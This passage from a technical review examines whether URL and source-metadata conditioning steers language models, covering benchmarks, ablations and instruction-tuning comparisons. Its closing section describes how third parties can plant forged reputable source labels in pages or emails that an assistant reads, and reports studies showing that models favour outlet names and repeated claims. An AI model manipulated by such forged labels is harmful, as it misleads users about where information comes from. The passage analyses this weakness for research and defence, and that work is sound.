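If we treat the two models' results as coming from separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points at 1 billion weights and 1.4 at 3 billion, so each gain is about two standard errors. The true error from the choice of questions is probably somewhat smaller, because both models answered the same ones. But Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model once, with a fixed random seed. The rates are averages over five runs of the test that differ only in the order of the answer options, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ from the first.

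The paper also concludes that the gain from training grows with model size, but the evidence for that is thin. The two gains differ by 1.03 points, well within the margin of error, and the gain shrank from 29% to 13% of the standard model's rate.

#### Why articles and questions give different answers

On news articles, the balance between prompt and training is reversed. The header lowers the standard model's perplexity by only 0.12, while the conditioned model with a header is 0.64 below the standard model without one. So the prompt alone yields about a fifth of the improvement. (Without a header the conditioned model is worse than the standard one, as one would expect of a model that has had no cooldown.)

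The wording of the question prompts probably explains much of this contrast. For a question about Sri Lanka, the header for the larger models contains an invented address, www.globalfactcheck.org/lk, along with the country's name, its two-letter code and "Asia". A sentence below the header tells the model to answer for Sri Lanka and no other country. A standard model can make good use of this prompt because it is plain prompting with an added header. The news articles came with their real URLs, which are less informative to a standard model.

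The prompts also differed between the two sizes. The prompt for the smaller models said that the question was about Sri Lanka, but it left out the warning against other countries and laid out the answer options differently. Both models of each size received the same prompt, so the comparison within each size is fair, but the increase from 6% to 21% may reflect the change in wording as well as size.

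The switching test is therefore good evidence about country labels but weaker evidence about a bare URL, which barely changed the standard model's average in the MeCo experiments.

### Asking for a source in ordinary words

Most people who want text in the manner of Wikipedia will simply ask for it. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, tested such requests on the models of the time, including ChatGPT. They added a sentence after each question and measured how much of the reply matched Wikipedia word for word. Their measure, the QUIP-Score, is

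QUIP = (25-character strings in the reply that occur in Wikipedia) / (all 25-character strings in the reply).

Twenty-five characters is about five words. Wikipedia pages score 99.9%, and a random sample of documents from a mixed training collection scores 17%, so text can overlap with Wikipedia a fair amount without quoting it.

The table shows results for ChatGPT, all in per cent. Natural Questions is a set of short factual questions. The model also had to write an explanation for each one, and the quoted share refers to that explanation. ELI5 consists of questions about everyday puzzles that need longer explanations.

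| Request after the question | Natural Questions, quoted | Natural Questions, correct | ELI5, quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 | 24.1 |
| Answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3 | 34.8 | 26.5 |
| Use only what can be attributed to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9 | 28.0 |
| Go to www.wikipedia.org and find direct quotes | 32.9 | 31.7 | 25.8 |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6 | 21.9 |
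| Use no information from Wikipedia | 32.0 | 32.0 | 24.7 |

Naming a source in words steered the model. The strictest Wikipedia request raised the quoted share by about four points on both sets, and asking for Reddit lowered it by six points on one and two on the other. Telling the model to avoid Wikipedia hardly changed the share, which rose slightly on ELI5. Asking for a different source seems to have worked better than asking the model to avoid one.

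The request that contained Wikipedia's address did not increase quoting on Natural Questions, and it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. ChatGPT could not follow the instruction because it could not visit the site in this test, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the address itself. Phrasing did affect accuracy on Natural Questions, which ranged from 27.6% to 34.8% across eight ways of invoking Wikipedia. Accuracy with no request was 32.9%, so the worst phrase lowered it by 5.3 points and the best raised it by 1.9.

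The method was meant to make a model invent less by getting it to quote more. Weller and colleagues checked 50 replies at each of four levels of quoting. They found invented claims in 10 of the replies that quoted least (20%) and 3 of those that quoted most (6%). These counts are small, and the replies in each group may have been about different subjects. The researchers also found that models quote more about people and things that appear often in their training text, and models presumably know more about those as well. So the correlation doesn't show that asking for quotes makes a given reply more accurate.

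Weller and colleagues compared an 11-billion-weight version of T5, trained to continue text but not instruction-tuned, with FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model of the same size. Asking for Wikipedia roughly doubled FLAN-T5's quoting but made little difference to T5's. The request did not help the smallest FLAN-T5 and OpenAI models.

These results mean that small base models are the worst models for testing a plain request, but nearly all the evidence on URL steering comes from them. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, for example, the standard model had 1.5 billion weights and received the URL or topic label as bare text, with no request. It probably wouldn't have been able to follow one.

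Developers can also train a model to quote more. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) describes a way to do this using the same QUIP measure. The model writes several replies to each prompt, and a program pairs replies that are similar in length but differ clearly in how much they quote. Further training then makes the model more likely to produce the reply in each pair that quotes more. Matching the lengths keeps the training from also favoring longer or shorter replies. Afterward, users no longer have to ask for quotation, but the model is trained to quote from one fixed corpus, which the developer chooses instead of the user.

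No one appears to have published a repeat of the "according to" experiments on chat models from 2025 or 2026. The 2023 results are a poor guide to these newer models, though they suggest that larger and better-tuned models respond more strongly to the request.

### What instruction tuning costs and what it can express

URL steering requires the developer to keep the URLs in the pretraining text. Someone who has only the finished model can't add them without further training. Pretraining is expensive even at a small scale. Each MAPLE model with 1 billion weights took about five days to pretrain on four high-end graphics processors. But if a developer is pretraining a model anyway, including the URLs adds almost nothing to the expense.

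Instruction tuning needs a finished base model and a large set of example conversations. Castillo and colleagues tuned their 3-billion-weight model on about 1.2 million conversations, roughly 0.1% as many tokens as they used in pretraining. The examples are harder to get than URLs because a person or another model has to write them, but anyone with access to the weights can do the training.

A URL also gives users less control over individual features than an instruction does, because it brings a source's subjects, tone, layout and reliability together. A user can't write an address for "an encyclopedia entry of a hundred words, in the first person, without dates", but can give an instruction-tuned model that exact request and correct the result in the next message. However, a site's style is often hard to describe. Someone who wants text that could pass for a thread on a particular gardening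 forum can supply its address even if they can't list what makes it recognisable. A plain request can name the forum too, though it is an open question whether a chat model would then imitate it as closely as a URL-conditioned model, because instruction tuning tends to pull a model's writing towards one polite, helpful manner.

### Does URL steering survive instruction tuning?

Most people use models that have had extensive further training, so a method that works only on base models would be of little use to them. Gao and colleagues did not study how metadata conditioning interacts with later training, and Fan and colleagues left instruction tuning to future work.

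Some evidence comes from the MAPLE study, in which Mukherjee and colleagues tuned their models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, using LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a set of added ones. They also tested released models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral, whose developers had not, as far as anyone knows, trained them with this header. The table gives each model's switching rate with country labels in the prompt. The figures for the conditioned models differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from a single ordering of the answer options.

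| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned, 1 billion weights | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Conditioned, 3 billion weights | 25.1% | 13.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 16.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.3% | 23.2% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 16.2% | 18.5% |

The conditioned models still responded to the label after tuning, but the larger one switched only about half as often as before. This may be partly due to the tuning data. To keep the format familiar, Mukherjee and colleagues put a header above each Alpaca example, with an invented domain, such as www.factquizmaster.com, and a country unrelated to the example. These headers didn't help predict the response, so the tuning may have taught the model to rely on them less. The accuracy advantage, however, stayed about the same. On questions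 that leave out the country, the tuned model with 3 billion weights beat its standard counterpart by 10.1 points, compared with 9.2 points before tuning.

Both accuracy gains are measured between the extremes, a conditioned model with labels and a standard model without them. A tuned standard model might well get most of its switching from the prompt alone, as a standard base model did. The tuning was also unusually mild, because it used LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place, and kept the source headers in the data throughout. Developers normally change all the weights, tune on conversations without source headers, and follow up with reinforcement learning. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a URL's effect remains after that.

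The released models respond to a label without any metadata conditioning. The base version of Qwen2.5-3B switched as often as the conditioned base model of the same size, and the tuned version switched nearly twice as often as the tuned conditioned model. Qwen2.5-3B had trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. Most of the conditioned base model's efficiency must come from training on news and testing on questions about news, rather than from the labels, because the standard MAPLE model came close to the same rate with the same small corpus.

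The spread among released models is a reason to be cautious about the measure. Qwen3.5-4B is larger and newer than most of the others but has one of the lowest rates, while tuning raised Gemma-4-E4B's rate from 2.3% to 23.2%. Qwen3.5-4B can very likely identify which country a prompt is about. The test compares scores for the listed options, not what the model would write, and some models may be better suited to that kind of scoring.

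Training on headers seems to help in one case where prompting doesn't, which is when the question already names the country and the header is redundant. On the 17,000 questions of this kind, adding the header lowered the accuracy of the tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B by 8.5 points and of the Qwen2.5-3B base model by 3.7. Unfamiliar lines at the top of a prompt can evidently reduce accuracy. The conditioned model with 3 billion weights did not show this drop and finished 2.1 points ahead of its standard counterpart. A user of an ordinary model can easily avoid the problem by leaving out the header and naming the country in the question.

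### Against a model that has learned to do as asked

The closest thing to a direct comparison between conditioning and instruction tuning doesn't use URLs. Castillo and colleagues pretrained Mancelle-3B with a separate control channel that lists features the coming text should or shouldn't have, drawn from a set of 844 features with short descriptions. They then instruction-tuned the model with the channel still in use and tested whether it could work a given concept into its replies. They tested 100 concepts, with ten ordinary instructions for each. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored how clearly the concept was present, from 0 to 2.

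| Model | How it received the concept | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, instruction-tuned | Request in the prompt | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Request in the prompt | 1.19 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Request in the prompt | 1.21 |
| Mancelle-3B | Control channel | 1.31 |
| Pythia-2.8B, tuned again on steered replies | Request in the prompt | 1.61 |

Pythia is an older model of similar size with a comparable amount of pretraining, and Castillo and colleagues tuned it on the same ordinary conversations as their own model. Conditioning scored nearly three times as high as that baseline. Its advantage over Qwen and SmolLM3, which had far more training of every kind, was about 0.1 and could be due to chance. Those two models also wrote better replies, scoring 0.51 and 0.43 higher on a combined measure of fluency and instruction-following (also out of 2).

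The last row weakens the case for conditioning the most. Castillo and colleagues tuned the weak Pythia model a second time, on 361,000 replies that another model had written around some concept, with prompts that each asked for the concept. Mancelle-3B's tuning had included the same replies. Pythia's score rose from 0.45 to 1.61, the highest in the test, without any change to its pretraining.

The paper points out that the comparison favours the retrained Pythia, whose requests had the same form in training and in the test. Mancelle-3B trained on features extracted from the reply itself but was tested with features estimated from examples of the concept. The judge is also not very precise. Human raters gave exactly the same concept score as the judge 60% of the time, though they agreed with each other only 54% of the time. But scoring noise is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.3 over 100 concepts.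 A moderate amount of well-chosen tuning can apparently make a model do something when asked, without conditioned pretraining. Castillo and colleagues argue for the control channel mainly on the grounds that it holds up better when someone adds text meant to undo the steering.

As of 2026, no published study appears to compare a URL-conditioned model given a fitting URL with a current instruction-tuned model asked in words for the same thing.

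The gains on small base models can't stand in for that study, because the measured advantage depends heavily on the baseline. In the Pythia results, the same method looked three times as good as prompting or no better, depending on which model received the prompt. There is also reason to expect a URL to help instruction-tuned models less. On the question benchmarks, a URL helped most when the prompt had no worked examples, probably because it signaled that a short, conventional answer should follow. An instruction-tuned model is already trained to answer that way, so any gain from the URL would have to come from something else, such as the reliability or style of the source.

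The difference in ability is also large. The conditioned model with 1.6 billion weights scored 44.6% on ARC-Challenge with its URL. In tests by Castillo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 75.2% on the same benchmark with no URL. The models differ in size and were tested with different software, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap of thirty points. Fan and colleagues considered their base models too weak for a meaningful test of writing answers to the benchmark questions instead of choosing from given options, which is the kind of test that would matter most to a user.

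A fair test would take a conditioned and a standard model pretrained on the same data and give both the same full instruction tuning. Each would then do the same tasks with no source, with a URL, with a written request for that source, and with both the URL and the request. URL steering would have shown its value if the conditioned model with the URL beat the standard model with the request. StepFun could already run part of this test on a large scale. It pretrained the model in *Step 3.5 Flash* with domain and source labels, so it could compare those labels with written requests in the finished model. But without a matching model pretrained without the labels, it couldn't tell how much the labels in pretraining had contributed.

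## Ablations: does the meaning of a URL carry over to unseen addresses?

An invented address such as www.factquizmaster.com can steer a model only through the parts of its name. There is little direct evidence that this works. The half-point gain from the quiz addresses could be chance, and CTRL's invented URLs all combined a real domain with a made-up path.

Ablations, experiments that remove or alter one part of a method to find out what it contributes, provide some indirect evidence. Researchers have swapped URLs for random strings, cut them into pieces and kept only the common ones. Most of these experiments tested the model without a URL in the prompt, so they are better evidence about why training with URLs helps than about steering.

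### Reading an unfamiliar name

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, probably splits "factquizmaster" into shorter strings, perhaps "fact", "quiz" and "master", which also appear in other addresses and ordinary text in the model's training data. In many tokenizers, the "quiz" inside an address is a different token from the "quiz" that follows a space in a sentence, so the model also has to learn that the two are related. Web pages help it learn this because links to quiz sites often appear near the word "quiz".

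The words in a domain name are a useful clue to what a site contains. *Homepage2Vec* (2022), a system that sorts websites by subject, uses them as one of its inputs, along with endings such as .edu and .biz.

Metadata conditioning should also give a model practice with unfamiliar domain names. When the model trains on its first document from a domain, the address can improve predictions only through the parts of the domain name or through information about the site in earlier documents from other domains. Rare domains provide much more of this practice than common ones.

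#### Frequent, rare and invented domains

How much the words in a name should matter depends on how many of the site's pages the model has seen. One of the fifty largest domains in DCLM is www.fool.com, which belongs to the Motley Fool, a site about investing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word "fool" alone would lead a model to expect jokes on 70% of the pages, and that this expectation counts for as much as ten documents. After n documents from the site, of which q are jokes, a sensible estimate of the share of jokes is

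(10 × 0.7 + q) / (10 + n).

- For an invented domain, n is 0 and the estimate stays at 0.70.
- For a rare real domain with five documents and no jokes, it is 7/15, or about 0.47.
- For a frequent domain with 1,000 documents and ten jokes, it is 17/1,010, or about 0.02.

A network doesn't calculate this sum, and no one knows how many documents' worth of evidence a name gives a real model. But the example shows why success with Wikipedia's address is poor evidence that invented addresses will work. If DCLM documents average a thousand tokens, Wikipedia's address appeared above more than 300,000 of them in the main MeCo run, so the model could have learned what follows the address without using the word "wikipedia" at all.

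Ordinary chat models show the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar sites. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) examines how well a GPT model labels the political leaning of news sites from their domains. The model left 32.3% of the most popular sites unclassified, compared with 93.3% of low-popularity sites. Political leaning is a hard case because few newspapers state it in their names, whereas the words in a name should reveal a site's subject or genre more often.

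They can also mislead. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) gives examples of two chat models rating sites that were new to them. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrongly took migrationcenter.co.uk for an immigration and visa service because of its name. Google's Gemma 3 invented an owner for quantisophy.com, with a doctorate in theoretical physics and a career in volatility trading, and rated the site highly credible. These are a few chosen examples, and the models were rating sites, not writing in the sites' style.

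Guessing a site's content from its address is a problem when the user wants to imitate a particular obscure site. When the address is invented, there is no real site to imitate, so the guess only has to match what the user meant the name to suggest.

### Random strings in place of addresses

Gao and colleagues tested whether the gain from MeCo's training depends on the words in the URLs. They replaced each domain with its own random string, so every Wikipedia page carried the same string, but one unrelated to the word "encyclopedia" or the site's name. They also tried several other labels. Each row of the table gives the results for one model with 1.6 billion weights, tested on the same ten question sets as before, with no label in the prompt.

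| Label above the training documents | Example | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | | 55.7 |
| Domain (MeCo) | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Random string for each domain | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Full URL | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
| Topic written by another model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |
| Domain if among the top 0.2%, otherwise "unknown" | en.wikipedia.org | 56.4 |
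| Domain if among the top 2%, otherwise "unknown" | en.wikipedia.org | 56.3 |
| Ending only | org | 56.2 |

Random strings worked as well as real domains, so the training gain seems to need only a signal that certain documents belong together. Short topic descriptions also worked about equally well, so the groups don't have to be websites. Generating these descriptions took some 1,500 hours of GPU time, about as much as training the model. Gao and colleagues suggest that grouping may help the model learn to give more weight to useful sources, or may help it organise the whole corpus better without rating its parts by quality.

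With a single run per label, the equal scores can't rule out a small contribution from meaning, perhaps a few tenths of a point. But they make it unlikely that meaning accounts for most of the gain.

When steering, a user of the random-string model could presumably still ask for Wikipedia's style by supplying the string that had stood for Wikipedia, but a new string would be useless because nothing connects it to any kind of page. The address www.factquizmaster.com would probably have no more effect on this model than on a standard one, since both could have learned about addresses only from ordinary web text. So if an invented address steers a MeCo model more than it steers a standard model, the likely reason is that training on real URLs linked words in addresses to kinds of text. This is an inference, since Gao and colleagues report no steering test of the random-string model, which would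 be an excellent control.

The random-string result also weakens one possible argument for invented addresses. Training with meaningless strings improves the model as much as training with URLs, so the improvement doesn't show that the model has learned what the URLs mean.

### Common domains, rare domains and endings

Web documents are spread very unevenly across sites. In DCLM, the top 2% of domains supply 65.1% of the documents, and each of these domains has more than about 100. The top 0.2%, with more than about 1,000 documents each, supply 41.6%. On average, a domain in the top 2% has about ninety times as many documents as one outside it. But no single site dominates, since even Wikipedia, the largest, supplies 0.256% of the documents. The fifty largest sites together supply only about 4%.

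A little over a third of the documents therefore come from domains that each appear fewer than about 100 times in training. If a model learns to interpret the names in URLs, it probably learns much of this from these rarer domains, because it can learn the address of each of the largest sites as a unit.

Gao and colleagues tested whether rare domains contribute to the training gain by replacing their names with the word "unknown". Scores fell from 56.7 to 56.4 when only the top 0.2% of domains kept their names, and to 56.3 when the top 2% did. They conclude that the model benefits from rare domains as well as common ones.

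That conclusion is shaky. Moving from the top 0.2% to the top 2% restored the names of domains that hold almost a quarter of all documents, and the score didn't rise. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the random-string result. A model can learn very little from a random string that appears above only a handful of documents, so if names on rare domains matter, random strings should lose some of the gain too. Perhaps a string helps even when very few documents share it. Or perhaps differences of 0.3 or 0.4 points between single training runs are mostly chance, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about rare domains.

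Endings alone, such as "org" or "com", gave 56.2, about half of the full gain. An ending groups millions of unrelated pages together. Two results in *Beyond URLs* also fit the idea that finer groups work better. Fine-grained quality scores and topic labels each raised the average from the standard model's 46.7 to 47.3, but coarse versions of the same labels did not improve it.

### Which part of the URL matters?

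A full URL such as https://en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata has three parts: the prefix "https://", the domain "en.wikipedia.org" and the path "wiki/Metadata". *Beyond URLs* trained a model on each part separately and tested it with empty metadata on nine question sets.

| Part shown in training | Average of nine | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 46.7 | 45.1 |
| Prefix | 46.6 | 43.0 |
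| Path | 46.9 | 44.7 |
| Domain | 47.2 | 46.4 |
| Full URL | 47.7 | 46.9 |

The domain was the most useful single part, but the whole URL did better than any part alone. *Beyond URLs* takes this to mean that the domain and path carry complementary information. But in the Princeton experiments, adding the path raised the average by only 0.1 points. Scores changed more on some individual benchmarks, rising 4.5 points on CommonsenseQA and falling 2.9 on TruthfulQA.

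Attention weights are a poor guide to which part of a URL steers the model. A transformer draws on earlier tokens through attention, and the weights show how much each token contributes at a given step. Across 100 documents, a large share of the attention to the URL went to the prefix, which is nearly the same for every page and brought no gain in training. Transformers often attend to fixed opening tokens in this way because the weights in each attention head must add up to 1, and these tokens absorb weight that isn't needed elsewhere.

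Training loss would also have been misleading. With the path alone, the loss fell almost as fast as with the full URL, yet the benchmark average was only 0.2 points above the standard model's. A path often contains words from the headline, and the model probably lowered its loss by copying them. Copying can still help someone steer the subject of a text, but it requires no knowledge of the site.

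Another result from the same study complicates the grouping explanation. The researchers placed the same five new tokens above every document, and the average still rose to 47.1, even though the tokens carried no information about the source. The model's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the text, as if it had used them to build its own quality label. The prefix is also nearly constant, but it gave 46.6. Since two labels that carry almost no information can differ by half a point, the half-point gap between the domain and the full URL should be interpreted cautiously.

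### News addresses and missing continents

In the MAPLE study, Mukherjee and colleagues also tested which fields of the news header matter. They trained models with 1 billion weights using headers that contained only the URL, only the country, only the continent, or the URL plus one of the other two. On unseen articles, the URL alone lowered perplexity nearly as much as the full header. The country or continent alone lowered it less, and adding either to the URL changed little.

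Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the URL carries most of the geographic signal, and 42.7% of the URLs in the training corpus do include a country code, usually in the ending, as in .uk or .in. But the country field names the country every time, so it should have done at least as well as the URL if geography were all that mattered. The URL must contribute something else, such as the identity of the newspaper and its usual subjects. Some of its advantage may again be copying, since news URLs also have paths and the header comes before the headline.

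A test of the model's internal activations is better evidence that it had learned where newspapers come from. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the country from the activations at the end of the header. It was right for 89.5% of 1,000 unseen documents, about twice the share of training URLs that include a country code. For a model without metadata, a similar classifier using the activations at the end of the headline was right for 52.0%. The country may have been easy to guess for some of the URLs without a code, but the result suggests that the model had linked many outlets' names to countries. Most of the outlets were probably in the training data, so the test is little evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar names.

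They also tried six short prompts whose natural continuation differs between the United States and Britain, such as one about football that could lead to "quarterback" or "striker". With URL metadata, the locally appropriate word ranked 64th on average among possible next tokens, compared with 201st for the model without metadata. This is an improvement, but a word ranked 64th will rarely appear in sampled text.

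#### Training without a continent

In another experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues removed one continent's articles at a time and trained on the other three, once with headers and once without. Leaving out any continent raised perplexity on that continent's articles and on a test set drawn from all four. Perplexity rose both with correct headers and with none, so the headers did not make up for the missing articles.

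Removing American news from the training data did the least damage. When Mukherjee and colleagues grouped the test articles by similarity, American and European ones often fell into the same group, and the largest group was 43% American and 37% European. The model trained without American news had evidently still been trained on plenty of similar text. A label for an unseen region may work better when that region's text resembles text in the training data.

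This experiment comes close to testing unseen addresses, because a model trained without African news is tested with African newspapers' URLs that were not in its training data. However, the reported comparison is with a model trained on African news. It shows that the label can't replace the articles, but not whether the label helped at all. Testing that would require giving the same model the same African articles twice, once with the correct label and once with a label from another continent.

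### What an unseen address cannot supply

In the mixture formula, an address only reweights the sources the model has learned. If none of those sources contains a fact, no reweighting will produce it except by luck.

The answer to the MAPLE question about which department publishes Sri Lanka's census is the Department of Census and Statistics. Given a Sri Lankan address, a model trained without Asian news might assign a higher probability to government departments, and "statistics" is a good guess for part of the name. The result would look like local knowledge but be a guess based on other countries. An invented address such as www.2040electionresults.com would presumably work the same way, and might produce a convincing but made-up table of parties and percentages.

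An address may still help a model combine things it learned separately. For example, a model that has seen beetle encyclopedias and joke forums, but never a joke forum about beetles, might write one when www.beetlejokes.com is put before the prompt. None of the ablations tests this kind of generalisation.

### The experiment that would settle it

Castillo and colleagues tested something similar for their separate control channel. A user describes a new concept in one sentence, and a program converts the sentence into a combination of the model's 844 existing features. When the program only matched the sentence to the wording of the feature descriptions, the resulting combination had a cosine similarity of just 0.03 to the one fitted from examples of the concept (1 would be a perfect match, and 0 no relation). A correction learned from other concepts raised the similarity on new ones to 0.41.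 So similar wording was a poor guide to which features would produce the concept. A URL-conditioned model might do better, since it learns from the start what kind of text follows which words, but this result is a reason not to assume that a name will have the effect it suggests.

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Mukherjee and colleagues report a steering test with domains deliberately kept out of training. Such a test would start by choosing a few hundred real domains of known types, such as recipe blogs, law firms and quiz sites, and removing all their pages from the training data. Ideally, it would also remove other pages' mentions of them. The researchers would then train a conditioned model, a standard model and a random-string model on what remained, and give each of them the same prompts under these addresses:

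- a frequent domain of the wanted type that stayed in the training data;
- a real domain of that type that the researchers had removed;
- an invented name that suggests the type;
- a nonsense name with the same number of tokens;
- a misleading name that suggests a different type;
- no address.

The nonsense name serves as a control. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026), which studies how models that read images judge news articles, uses a similar one. It puts either a real newspaper's name or a made-up one at the top of the page, to separate the effect of a known newspaper from the effect of having any name there.

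If the conditioned model uses the words in domain names, the removed domains and the invented names should work about equally well, and both should beat nonsense names. If it relies on having seen the site, only the frequent domain should have much effect. The misleading names would show how strongly the words affect the output when the model knows nothing else about the site. Removing www.fool.com would be an especially good test, because a model that had never seen the site might well answer a question about pensions with a joke.

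The number of names matters more than the number of texts. Testing a thousand texts under www.factquizmaster.com would measure the effect of that one name precisely but would not show whether other names work. If the effect varies between names with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average over 50 names has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Nonsense names need the same variety, since some will sound like medicines or software companies by chance.

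The researchers would need two measures. They could sample text and have people or a classifier identify its type, which would show the effect a user sees. They could also compare the model's loss on real pages from the removed domains after the right address and after a nonsense one. The second measure is more sensitive because it uses every token, but they should leave the path out of the address, because the model could copy words from it and inflate the domain's measured effect.

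Gao and colleagues have released their models, so anyone with a suitable graphics processor could compare invented, nonsense and misleading names on an existing MeCo model and its standard counterpart. Only the test with removed domains and the random-string control require new training.

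## Forged sources and contradicting text

A source URL is ordinary input, so anyone who writes part of a model's input can add one. The model has no mechanism for checking whether the text below the URL came from that site. It also wasn't trained to detect false URLs, since every URL placed above a training document was the document's real URL.

Someone who puts en.wikipedia.org above "Tim Cook is" knows that Wikipedia didn't write the prompt. They chose the false address for its effect and can remove it. But people who later read the output may not know how the user produced it. A very high guidance strength can make the imitation so absurd that readers notice it, but ordinary conditional inference usually won't.

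A third party can also supply the source label. Assistants often read web pages, emails and search results that the user hasn't seen, and whoever wrote them can put a reputable name at the top. The user didn't choose that label, may never see it, and has no reason to want its effect.

How easily an outsider can imitate the training format depends on how it marks metadata. MeCo's label is plain text, "URL:" followed by a domain, which any web page can contain. Fan and colleagues enclosed their metadata in two special tokens, and a program that prepares the input can be set not to produce those tokens from outside text. An outsider then can't open a new metadata block, but can still write the address in ordinary characters, and even a standard model responds to that. In MeCo's training data, the label appeared only at the start of a document, so it is hard to predict what one in the middle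 would do.

### The same story under different names

Most of the evidence about third-party labels comes from instruction-tuned models, which respond to source names without any known metadata conditioning. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve such models from six developers. In the main news experiment, the model played an editor and chose which of two short articles, each labeled with an outlet's name, better met journalistic standards. Another language model had written both articles, with different wording but equivalent content. The experiment paired every outlet with every other one and controlled for the order of the articles.

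They then calculated what share of its comparisons each outlet won. If the names made no difference, every outlet would win about half, and the standard deviation of the shares would be close to 0. If a model followed a strict ranking, the top outlet would win every comparison and the bottom one none, and the standard deviation would be about 29 points. The table gives the results for a set of left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist news outlets. The first column of figures is for tests in which the model ranked two outlets by name alone, and the second is for tests in which it chose between articles.

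| Model | Names only | Articles with names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Llama (8 billion weights) | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.7 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.7 | 10.7 |

When shown only the outlets' names, most of these models ranked them in a nearly strict order. Showing the articles as well weakened this preference but left much of it. The outlets' win rates had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so an outlet one standard deviation above average wins 68% of its comparisons, even though its articles are no better than the others.

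The smallest models generally had weaker preferences, but size doesn't explain everything. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Llama started from the same base model yet differed widely, so their later training must have made the difference.

Some of these preferences are sensible. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about medicine and 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. A person who couldn't check the papers might choose similarly. A source's reputation is useful evidence as long as the label is true. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether models should have such preferences.

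The researchers also used real news, with three articles on each of 3,855 events, one each from the left, right and centre. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names between articles, the models' choices of which article to give a user shifted with the names, and they chose right-leaning articles more often under a left-leaning or centrist name.

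Telling models not to be "swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources" barely reduced the preference and sometimes increased it. Instructions worked better when they told a model what to favour. When asked to put price first in choosing between Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest one 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. Weller and colleagues had found a similar contrast with ChatGPT, which quoted Wikipedia more when asked to but hardly less when told to avoid it.

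#### A name, a handle and two addresses

A model may not connect different labels for the same source. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check, the news agency's fact-checking service, in 80% of comparisons when it was labeled by name. The figure was 53% with its handle on the social network X, @apfactcheck, and 51% with the address x.com/apfactcheck, about what a source with no reputation would get. Using the address of its own website caused no such drop.

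The real organisation loses its advantage when an article reaches the model under a social media address. The result also suggests that a forger would do better with the organisation's plain name than with an obscure but genuine handle. Khan and colleagues warn that people could craft deceptive identities to exploit this uneven recognition, but they tested only real identities, so they didn't measure how well a lookalike would work.

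A model trained on domains alone has a cruder version of the problem. The fact-checkers' address and an impostor's would both be shortened to x.com, so the model couldn't tell the two accounts apart by their addresses. The impostor would therefore gain nothing from a convincing handle.

### Invented sources and repeated claims

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied kinds of source by inventing both the sources and the facts, to keep what models had learned about real outlets from affecting the results. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, events and other things. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals. Thirteen instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion weights had to choose between the two answers,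 A and B.

The measure is the change in a model's answer when the sources appear:

preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources).

If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 without sources and 0.70 when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Every conflict appeared in both orders, so a tendency to choose the first table couldn't produce a preference for either source.

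Overall, the models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and both above individuals and social media users. Eleven of the thirteen preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All thirteen favoured a claim with a source over one marked "No source available", even when the source was a random username. A forger therefore may not need to use a real institution's name, since an invented one already helps. Most models also answered when they had no good basis for it. When the tables had sources, nine of the thirteen gave the option "Can't be answered" an average probability below 13%.

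Repetition could reverse the models' ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues paired a claim from a government source, the kind models preferred most, with a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average shift in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
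| One table that names both users | 6.2 |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 |

Every model switched to the social media claim with two tables, but the models kept their preference for the government with one table that named both users. A claim should gain weight from a second independent source, not from repetition, but the models responded mainly to the text appearing twice.

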